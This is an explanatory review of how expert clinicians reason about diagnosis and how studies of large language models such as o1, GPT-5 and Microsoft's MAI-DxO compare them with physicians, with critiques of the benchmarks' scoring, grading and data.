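# AI and expert reasoning in medical diagnosis, and how clinicians should check AI output

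## What diagnostic reasoning is and what it would mean to reproduce it

Medical diagnosis is the process of working out which disease or condition explains a patient's complaint. A doctor takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests and decides what the results mean, usually with some uncertainty remaining. Doctors get it wrong fairly often. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites two estimates for the United States. Singh and colleagues used three large observational cohorts to estimate an error rate of 5.08% in outpatient care, which affects about 12 million adults a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues later attributed about 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year to diagnostic error, with fifteen conditions accounting for more than half of that harm.

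Many doctors now put their cases to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and generate it. This raises the questions of whether such a model reasons about a patient as an expert clinician does, and how a clinician should check its output. Answering one question does not settle the other. A model can name the right disease by a route no doctor would take, perhaps because the case is worded like a published report in its training data. It can also reach the wrong disease through an orderly argument in the vocabulary of a good consultant, which may encourage automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's wrong advice. We need some account of how experts reason to see what a model would have to do to reason like one.

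### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

*Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning* (Bowen, 2006) explains diagnostic reasoning through an invented patient. A 54-year-old man wakes in the night with the worst pain he has ever had, in a knee that was fine when he went to bed. He has had two similar attacks in the same knee, nine months and two years earlier, with no trouble in between. Two trainee doctors see him separately and collect much the same facts: no injury, no fever, and a red, swollen and tender knee. When the supervising doctor asks for a cause, the trainee who has seen little of this problem suggests infection, rheumatoid arthritis and Lyme disease, and does not strongly favor any of them. The trainee who has seen it before says the man has acute gout.

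Bowen describes a step between the facts and the answer that clinicians often take without noticing. This is the "problem representation", a one-sentence summary of the case in abstract terms. "Last night" becomes acute onset, "I've had problems like this before" becomes recurrent, and the sore knee becomes a disease of a single joint. This summary is easier to match with what the doctor remembers, because experienced clinicians store much of their knowledge as illness scripts. An illness script is a clinician's picture of who gets a disease, how it presents and how it develops. Bowen's sample script for gout begins with the people at risk (men, those aged 40 or over, drinkers, users of diuretics). It then explains how abnormal uric acid metabolism leaves crystals in a joint and inflames it, and ends with the resulting acute, recurrent pain in one joint, usually at the base of the big toe.

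A doctor also uses a script to predict what other features a case should have. The experienced trainee says that he would have expected gout in the toe, but he accepts the mismatch because gout can affect the knee. He then considers other diagnoses. He can find no place where an infection might have entered, and the man looks too well to have an infected joint. The patient's other joints are normal, which counts against rheumatoid arthritis. The result is a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, with reasons for the ranking. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes this process as judging how well the actual features of a case match the expected ones, and filling the script's empty slots with details of the patient.

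In practice, the steps form a loop. In notes added to the article fifteen years later, Bowen and two colleagues explain that an early summary of the problem prompts hypotheses, which prompt further questions, and the answers change the summary. They also note that generating long lists of possible diagnoses is not associated with accuracy, which matters because a machine can generate a long list in seconds.

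Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of diagnostic reasoning is deliberate. On the earliest account, doctors form a few hypotheses early and use them to decide what to look for. Elstein had done much to establish this account, but when he and Schwarz reviewed thirty years of research in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (2002), they found it inadequate. Successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both tested hypotheses, so the strategy could not explain the difference between them. Accuracy depended more on how well a doctor knew the particular field. Experts on familiar ground often recognised a case without explicit testing, because it resembled a patient they remembered or a general prototype. Elstein and Schwarz concluded that clinicians solve easy cases by recognition and difficult ones by systematic testing, and that which cases are easy depends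 on the clinician. Norman (2005) likewise attributed expertise to having several representations of medical knowledge available, rather than to a particular strategy or skill.

Modern accounts of diagnostic reasoning usually describe experts as moving between two modes of thought, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and analytic. In the research that Sánchez reviews, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training directed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. This research does not support blaming errors on the fast mode and prescribing more deliberation.

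If experts differ from novices mainly in what they know, and the same expert works differently on easy and hard cases, then "reasoning like an expert" is not a single procedure that a model could copy.

A common cause of diagnostic error, according to *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the alternatives. A trainee who heard about the two earlier attacks, thought of gout and never took the man's temperature would have closed prematurely, even if the man did have gout. The paper also notes that diagnostic reasoning includes deciding what information to collect as well as judging what is likely given the information at hand.

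### Revising a probability

Collecting a finding is of no use unless the doctor then changes her opinion by the right amount. The standard rule here is Bayes's theorem. It starts from the pre-test probability, the chance that the patient has the disease before the result is known, which may be the known prevalence or simply the doctor's impression. The strength of the evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of the disease. This ratio is the share of people with the disease who get that result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. The outcome is the post-test probability. In odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

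post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of some disease. The odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 0.56, which is a probability of about 36% (0.56 divided by 1.56). A negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers the odds to 0.022, or a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same answer. A test with these two ratios detects five in six people who have the disease and correctly clears five in six who do not. Among 600 such patients, the results would be as follows.

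| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| No disease | 90 | 450 | 540 |
| Total | 140 | 460 | 600 |

Of the 140 patients with a positive result, 50 (36%) have the disease, as do 10 (2%) of the 460 with a negative result. The test catches 83% of cases, but a patient who tests positive is still more likely not to have the disease. Elstein and Schwarz list two standard errors here: confusing the 83% with the 36%, and neglecting how common the disease was to begin with. If the patient's probability of disease had been 50% before the test, the same positive result would have raised it to 83%.

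The calculation is simple because the example has one test and one disease, but real findings overlap. Fever and a raised white cell count are partly the same evidence of infection, so a doctor who multiplied in the full ratio for each would become too confident. Elstein and Schwarz also insist that the theorem states how people should revise their opinions, not how they actually do. They thought probably only a minority of clinicians used it in daily practice.

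People tend to revise their opinions too little. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first idea or piece of information, so that the final opinion stays too close to the starting point. A doctor who began at 10%, saw the positive result above and moved only to 20% would have anchored. Anchoring differs from premature closure, in which the doctor stops looking, because an anchored doctor may order every relevant test and still give the results too little weight. Under Bayes's theorem, the order in which facts arrive should make no difference, but in the experiments that Elstein and Schwarz review, people gave more weight to information presented later in a case. They caution that nobody had established how common these errors are in practice, and they thought expert reasoning was very likely to be right in most cases.

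### From early programs to language models

The idea that a computer might do this work is older than most of the research just described. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959), the computer scientist Ledley and the radiologist Lusted used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to analyse how physicians reason. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), credit that paper with making complex diagnostic cases the standard for judging medical computing systems. Researchers came to prefer cases from the clinicopathological conferences of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each conference, an expert physician receives a real patient's history and preliminary results, reasons aloud to a differential and a final diagnosis, and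 then learns what the pathologists found (*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, 2023). An early program, AAPhelp, came from Leeds University in 1971 and dealt only with acute abdominal pain (*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*). At the University of Pittsburgh, the clinician Jack Myers wanted to encode some of his own diagnostic expertise in a program. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, by Miller, Pople and Myers, describes the result, which covered all of internal medicine. On 19 of the published conferences, INTERNIST-I did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the expert discussants, and its developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use. Later, ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases of real patients to test four other programs,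 whose proportions of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

Myers and his colleagues put medical knowledge into their program by hand, but nobody does that for an LLM. Given the text of a case, an LLM computes a probability for each fragment of text that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It outputs "gout" because it calculated that the word was a likely continuation of the description of the knee.

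*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the stages of training that shape those calculations. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and some developers continue this stage on medical literature and patient records. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples, many of which spell out intermediate steps. Medical experts write some of these examples, and stronger models generate many of the rest. Finally, in reinforcement learning, developers score the model's outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Some score only whether the final answer is correct, while others also score the coherence of the steps or the safety of the advice.

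A model with this training can write a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the step-by-step text that comes before or with its answer. Because each new word depends on the words before it, a trace that precedes the answer can change the answer. But the trace is not necessarily a record of the model's computation. The model generates it in the same way as all its other text, and a sentence such as "the absence of fever makes infection less likely" may not correspond to anything that determined the diagnosis. A developer who rewards only correct answers has done nothing to make the trace match how the model reached them.

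Andrew Parsons, who studies clinical reasoning at the University of Virginia and is one of the annotators of Bowen's article, thinks this comes close to what a doctor does in diagnosis. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, he argues that the word "pneumonia" reliably follows certain symptoms in the medical literature, and that matching patterns in this way is "essentially the same thing" as fitting a patient to an illness script. He does not extend the claim to management reasoning, which covers decisions about tests, treatment, monitoring and follow-up, where several options may be reasonable and the choice depends on the patient. Sánchez distinguishes more sharply between the doctor's scripts and remembered patients and the machine's statistical associations, which lack experience or a body, but labels the account of the machine a hypothesis that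 no direct comparison has established. Parsons's analogy has not been established that way either. It fits the fast recognition of a familiar disease fairly well, but is less useful for explaining how the trainee noticed that the wrong joint was affected and went looking for signs of infection.

### Three senses of "reproduce"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reproduce", which covers at least three different claims about a model.

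In the most modest sense, a model reproduces diagnostic reasoning if it gives the same answers as expert clinicians. To test this, researchers give doctors and models the same vignettes (written patient cases) and score both against the confirmed diagnosis, preferably with judges who do not know which answers came from a machine. Much of Brodeur and colleagues' study of OpenAI's o1 models takes this form. Such studies are easy to run and interpret, but in a vignette somebody else has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. The published case conferences used in some studies are also an unusual sample. They are mostly puzzles with a definite, pathology-confirmed answer, and of the 302 that *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* drew on, 159 came from internal medicine and only 10 from psychiatry. Because these cases are published,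 a model may also have been trained on some of them.

A stronger claim is that the model uses evidence as an expert would, asking for the same findings, giving them similar weight and revising its opinion when they change. Testing this requires a case in which information comes out step by step, as it would in a consultation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) uses this design. A program called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and supplies information to the models and physicians trying to solve the case. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper can generate a synthetic one. Its replies do not reveal which results are real, so they do not show which tests the original doctors ran. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) is based on the view that the value of case conferences always lay more in how the discussant handled conflicting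 data than in the final diagnosis. It turns more than 7,000 of these conferences into a benchmark with ten kinds of task, including planning tests and handling omitted information.

In a simpler experiment, a researcher can change one finding and leave the rest of the case alone, present the same facts in a different order, or add a detail that should not matter. The researcher can then check changes in the model's probability estimates against Bayes's theorem, without relying on a doctor's opinion. A model that goes from 10% to 80% on a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 5 has raised its estimate too far, even if its final diagnosis is correct. A clinician can run a similar test on a single patient's case by asking the model what finding would change its answer and then adding that finding.

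The most ambitious claim is that the model goes through the same inner process as a clinician. Ren and colleagues describe this process, ideally, as a cycle of generating hypotheses from the first findings, working out what each would predict, and combining the evidence to reach the most probable diagnosis. They consider it unclear how closely current methods approximate this cycle. A trace that reads like such a cycle is weak evidence, for the reason already given. Better evidence would come from deleting or falsifying a step of the trace to see whether the diagnosis changes, or from searching the model's internal activity for something that represents "recurrent disease of a single joint" before the word "gout" appears.

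The human side of that comparison is also uncertain, because much of what researchers know about clinicians' thinking comes from asking them to solve cases aloud or to explain a patient's signs afterwards. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes these methods. A spoken account has some of the same weaknesses as a written trace. Bowen's expert trainee may not have been aware of the summary that led him to gout, and his teacher could only infer it from how he presented the case.

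## Models and doctors compared on written cases and hospital records

The most modest of the three senses of "reproduce", that a model gives the same answers as expert clinicians, has the most evidence. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies, and compares OpenAI's o1 models with several hundred physicians in six experiments. The research group was based mainly at Harvard, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Science* published the paper on 30 April 2026, sixteen months after the preprint, so the models were already old when it came out. OpenAI released o1-preview, used in five of the experiments, in September 2024, and the full o1, used in the sixth, that December.

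### Case conferences and the Bond score

The group's first experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. The o1-preview model produced a differential diagnosis for each case, and two physicians graded it on the Bond score, which does not depend on where the right diagnosis ranks in the list. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 or 2 for a looser relation, and 0 if nothing on it comes close.

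o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis in 78.3% of cases but put it first in only 52%. On 70 cases that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had also attempted, o1-preview scored 4 or 5 in 88.6% and GPT-4 in 72.9%. On 101 conferences that physicians had worked through for *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, o1-preview did better than those physicians, both on the first diagnosis and on the first ten.

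The blogger allenlimd's main complaint is that a scale that gives full marks for including the right answer favours long lists. The critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, also appeared as a letter to *Science*. According to the study's supplement, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in 66.3% of the 101 shared cases and in the top ten in 81.2%. A list of ten may still be a useful reminder, but a doctor has to decide which diagnoses to pursue.

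The group also asked the model which tests it would order next. In 136 cases, two physicians compared its plan with what the hospital had done. They judged the plan exactly right in 87.5% of cases, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. Again, the scoring did not penalize excess. For a patient with suspected Crohn's disease, the model proposed about thirty tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and consultations with four kinds of specialist. As allenlimd points out, the physicians still rated this plan helpful.

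### Written reasoning, management and probability

A second experiment assessed written reasoning as well as diagnosis. It used 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching program, and presented each case in four stages, from the first complaint to the test results. At each stage, o1-preview wrote a summary of the case, a ranked differential and a justification. Two physicians graded these on the ten-point R-IDEA score, which covers four parts of a clinical note: the summary, the differential, the argument for the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. o1-preview received full marks on 78 of 80 notes, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and 16 of 72 for residents (doctors in training).

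This is a large gap, but R-IDEA measures documentation. A model that writes out all four parts every time earns points that a busy doctor loses by considering an alternative and dismissing it without writing it down. The group also used the same cases for a measure more closely related to safety, counting how many of the cannot-miss diagnoses, the conditions too dangerous to overlook, appeared in the differentials at the triage stage. The median share for o1-preview was 0.92, which was not significantly higher than the share for GPT-4, attendings or residents. With only 18 usable cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

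The most quoted result concerns management reasoning. Models and doctors read five vignettes based on real patients and decided what to do next, and their answers were marked using a scheme that 25 physician experts helped develop. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors assisted by GPT-4, and 34% for doctors with conventional resources such as reference works and internet search. allenlimd looked at the marking scheme, most of which rewards thoroughness. One question, on unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for needless tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient has enough to eat. A question about antibiotics does give zero for wrong choices. Longer answers are unlikely to fully explain o1-preview's lead, though, because GPT-4 also tends to write at length and its score was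 close to the doctors'.

Six further vignettes come from a set of 105 difficult cases that researchers once used to test four earlier diagnostic programs. The owners of the cases have never released them publicly, so that no person or model could learn the answers. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors with conventional resources. But with only six cases, o1-preview's estimated lead over those doctors, about 20 percentage points, had a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Brodeur and colleagues found no robust improvement over earlier models on these landmark cases or on the cannot-miss diagnoses.

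The fifth experiment tested how o1-preview revised probabilities. In an earlier study, 553 practitioners had estimated the chance of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one, and an expert panel had worked out reference ranges from the literature. The group asked o1-preview each of the same questions 100 times. The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues gives these median answers after a positive result.

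| Disease | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac ischaemia | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The odds form of Bayes's theorem shows how far the answers on cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) diverged. The reference probabilities before and after a positive stress test imply a likelihood ratio of 2 to 3. The medians for o1-preview, 5% before and 10.9% after, imply a little over 2. The clinicians' medians, 10% and 70%, imply 21, and GPT-4's imply about 86. But a sound estimate for one disease does not guarantee a sound estimate for another, since on the urinary infection o1-preview's answer was more than ten times the top of the reference range and on average further off than the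 clinicians' answers.

In all five experiments, the doctors' results came from earlier studies that used the same cases. Because the doctors were tested at a different time and not always scored by the same graders, the size of each gap between doctors and models is less certain than it looks.

### Emergency-department records

The sixth experiment does not have this weakness. The group randomly selected patients who came to the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. For each of 76 patients, the group extracted the text in the record at three points: the nurse's triage, the emergency doctor's evaluation, and admission. Two attending physicians in internal medicine, o1, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, each read this text and gave up to five diagnoses at each point.

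Two other attendings had already read each full record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. To hide the source, a program reduced every answer to a ranked list of disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. The table shows the share of lists that scored 4 or 5 on the Bond score.

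| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, that was 51 patients for o1 against 42 and 38 for the doctors. (The preprint, which included three more patients, gave 65.8% for o1.) The differences were significant at the first two points but not at admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model found this history in the records and correctly suggested that lupus explained the patient's condition.

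The gap may have shrunk for at least two reasons. With more test results, the diagnosis depends less on good guessing. At the later stages, the model and the two physicians were also partly reading what a colleague already thought, because the emergency doctor's text includes a passage on medical decision-making and the admission note includes an assessment and plan. The triage result is therefore the most informative of the three about diagnosis from little information, although even at triage a nurse had talked to the patient and written down a presumptive diagnosis.

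Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that the model had beaten doctors in "emergency room decisions". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion on paper, with no patient to manage. The researchers also call the study a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

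### A test in which the model has to ask

In Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, the step-by-step test with the Gatekeeper program, a model or a doctor starts with a short abstract of the case and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Each visit and test has a price, so every attempt produces a diagnosis and a total cost.

Microsoft's own entrant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a program that directs a language model to play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose the next test. According to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*, an account of the 2025 preprint, it can also check the cost and its own reasoning before going on. In the preprint, MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 model spent 20% less than the doctors and 70% less than o3 alone, which implies that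 o3 alone spent more than two and a half times as much as the doctors. Ordering tests indiscriminately did not count against o1-preview in the case conferences, but here it raises the measured spending.

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as the underlying model and adds 325 emergency patients from the MIMIC-IV-ED research database to the preprint's 304 case conferences. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the conferences, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and in 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8%. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's estimated testing costs were between a third and a half of the doctors'.

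The comparison depends heavily on the conditions set for the doctors. The 21 physicians in the preprint had between five and twenty years of experience in the United States or Britain, and they solved 20% of the cases without access to the internet. The 2026 version lets doctors consult reference materials, which raises their score on the conferences from 22% to 36%. The headline claim of "up to four times" is based on doctors who had no such materials. With references the ratio is about 2.3, and on the emergency cases it is 1.7. The doctors were also generalists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that they were not specialists working together. A hospital would normally call in several specialists for the kind of case that reaches the *New England Journal*.

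Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, defends the design in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) by contrasting it with multiple-choice exams: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His criticism of exams is fair, but his benchmark still opens with a short summary, and another program answers the questions instead of a patient. The preprint acknowledged that the prices leave out discomfort and waiting times.

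### How far graders agree

Every figure above depends on someone judging whether an answer was close enough. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered such judgements from seven studies into GRAND-ROUNDS, described in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. The dataset holds 9,217 scores by 11 physicians for 5,250 answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Several members of the team also worked on the *Science* study, so they were examining their own methods.

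Two marks counted as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on the Bond score, or within 10% of the maximum on the other scales. Three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, then graded the same answers using the published marking schemes.

| Cases | Physicians' agreement with each other | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Case conferences | 92% | 87% |
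| NEJM Healer notes | 77% | 82% |
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% |
| Landmark cases | 67% | 68% |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% |

The definition is generous. In the emergency-department experiment, the two graders gave exactly the same mark only 54% of the time before discussing their differences. A one-point disagreement can matter, because a 4 counted as a success and a 3 as a failure.

The models' marks also differed from one another. On the landmark cases, Gemini gave an average mark of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. The 17-point gap between Gemini and Claude is almost as large as the lead over doctors that the *Science* study estimated on those cases. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude, for example, gave much lower marks than the physicians on the case conferences (71% against 88%) but slightly higher marks on the emergency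 cases.

In *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, using material that included 100 real queries from physicians. Their title states the result: *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. Hospitals therefore have good reason not to assume that a tool made for clinicians will give better answers. But Buckley and colleagues cite this comparison as an example of researchers using models as graders to answer high-stakes questions, and a narrow lead could depend on which model did the grading.

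The researchers' proposed remedy is PrecepTron, a smaller open model (Qwen3-32B) that they trained to grade like a particular panel of physicians, using between 2 and 46 graded cases per task. Training raised its agreement with the physicians from 82% to 92% on the case conferences and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases. A hospital can run it on its own computers, without sending patient records elsewhere. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, although in the emergency department it rated o1 equal to the physicians at every point, while the original graders had rated o1 higher at two. Because PrecepTron learns a panel's preferences, its grades follow that panel's standard and cannot be used to check whether the standard was right.

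Automated grading with PrecepTron made it practical to test GPT-5 at many points in each case, which would have produced too many answers for a human panel to grade. The team first gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case, then progressively more, and PrecepTron graded every answer. The test included 50 case conferences published from 2025 onward, whose full presentations run to about 1,080 words. After about 40 words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%. On the management cases, also with about 40 words, it earned at least 80% of the marks on four of five questions, probably in part because the questions themselves contain the key details.

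A doctor who stopped listening after 40 words would still score well under the marking schemes, even though this is a clear case of premature closure. Buckley and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may give high scores for early pattern matching without testing whether a model takes in new information and revises its first impression. Staged cases, as in the study behind Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, and a comparison of ten models on inpatients give more direct evidence about those steps.

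### Training data and the choice of patients

A model that read a case conference during training might recall the answer instead of working it out, a problem developers call contamination. This is a risk for o1-preview because its pretraining ended in October 2023, after the journal had published most of the 143 cases. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its results on cases from before and after that cutoff. Its list included the exact diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59).

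The test is weaker than it sounds because it includes so few later cases. The percentages are consistent with 87 correct out of 109 earlier cases and 25 out of 34 later ones, so the test could miss a true drop of 20 points. Carneiro's conclusion that contamination is unlikely but not excluded seems right for the conferences. Material that no model could have read provides better evidence. The landmark cases were unpublished when o1-preview scored 97% on them, and the emergency records were in a hospital's private files. Memorization cannot explain those results, so it is probably not the main reason for the others.

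The choice of patients is harder to dismiss. The Boston experiment covered only people whom the hospital admitted, and the *New England Journal* does not publish conferences on patients who turn out to have nothing wrong with them. Neither source shows how often a model would suggest a serious disease to someone with a passing virus, an error that a long differential makes more likely. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also told the Science Media Centre that the study does not analyze where the model failed. It is therefore unclear whether the 25 patients whom o1 got wrong at triage were a random mix or were mostly elderly people or people who spoke little English.

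The models also worked only from text that a clinician had already selected and worded. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that such tidy cases may overstate how well a model would do with messier records, and that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as a patient's distress. None of these comparisons changed any patient's treatment, so they could not measure harm or benefit. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, and Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess.

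## Tests of the reasoning behind the diagnosis

The right answer to a vignette does not show whether the model considered the alternatives. To test its reasoning, researchers release a case in stages and score the model at each one, change a detail to see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's written reasons. The best-known staged study comes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and its headline seems to contradict the case comparisons.

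### The Mass General Brigham study

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference. Each vignette has questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous topics. The models could see the earlier part of the case as they answered, and each model worked through every case three times. According to the Mass General Brigham press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential.

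The 80% failure rate depends on a strict scoring rule. The manual's questions ask the reader to select every option that applies. The models answered in free text, and a medical student matched each answer to the listed options. An answer counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included any incorrect one. A differential with four of the five expected diagnoses therefore fails, as does one with all five plus a sixth that is wrong according to the answer key.

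The models scored much higher when given partial credit. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a commentary on the study, reports partial-credit accuracy of about 75% for differentials and 85–95% for final diagnosis and management. Under the strict rule, it reports failure rates above 80% for differentials and below 40% for final diagnoses. The press release therefore appears to pair a lenient figure for the final diagnosis with a strict one for the differential. The models were worse at differentials under either rule, and Rao and colleagues used a regression to estimate the gap at about 21 percentage points of accuracy.

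A model that judges 75% of answer options correctly can still fail about 80% of questions if it must judge every option in a question correctly. Suppose a question has six options and the model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right 0.75⁶, or 18%, of the time, and fails the other 82%. The real questions vary and a model's errors are not independent, but under this rule a question with many correct options is still harder to get right than a question with one.

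The strict scoring rule accounts for most of the disagreement with Brodeur and colleagues. A list of ten diagnoses with the correct one in seventh place gets full marks on their Bond score but would almost certainly fail under the strict rule. Neither rule is close to what a clinician needs, because the Bond score ignores unnecessary suggestions and the strict rule treats omitting a cannot-miss diagnosis as no worse than adding an implausible one.

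Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians remain uncertain while they refine the possible diagnoses, whereas models settle on single answers too early. The failure rate alone cannot support that conclusion, because a model fails whether it lists too many diagnoses or too few. No doctors answered the questions either, and Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to compare models with doctors.

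The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which held the models back. Even so, models optimized for reasoning did better than the rest. Marc Succi, the corresponding author, says in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the models' differential diagnoses have improved little since his group put the same questions to an early version of ChatGPT in 2023. That may be true of the base models he tested, but many users now leave the reasoning setting on.

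The study also introduced a summary score called PrIME-LLM, which Succi recommends to hospital leaders for comparing products. To calculate it, one draws five axes from a central point, marks the model's accuracy in each domain on its own axis, and joins the marks. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a perfect model. The shape consists of five triangles with the same angle at the center, so the score reduces to a simple average of products, where a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the plot:

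PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

The PrIME-LLM formula is meant to penalize uneven performance, but it hardly does so. A model with 86% accuracy in all five domains scores 0.740, while a model with the same average accuracy, but 95% in four domains and 50% in the fifth, scores 0.732. The formula mostly squares the average, which spreads the models' scores out. Their overall accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90 and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, in almost the same order (the rank correlation was 0.98). A hospital would learn more from a model's accuracy in each of the five domains than from its PrIME-LLM score.

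The MSD cases test less of the diagnostic process than their staged format suggests. Models were given the next facts even after failing on the differential, so a poor list never led to a missed test. The study mainly supports "reproduce" in the modest sense of agreeing with an expert answer key, although it measures that agreement at several points.

### Cases in which the model must ask

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made the models find the facts themselves. Their test, OncoRounds, has 20 complex blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward and long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model reads a short scenario and may request further information one item at a time. It then commits to a diagnosis, a differential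 and a treatment plan. Another language model graded the answers, after the team had checked its accuracy against an experienced hematologist.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the 32 models, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models' requests for information decreased as the cases went on.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
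| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

In the last round, several models made only one or two requests before answering. They did not read the molecular test results or the data on response to treatment, although in blood cancers genetic findings often determine which treatment a patient should have. Braitsch and colleagues call this search satisficing, which means stopping once a plausible explanation turns up.

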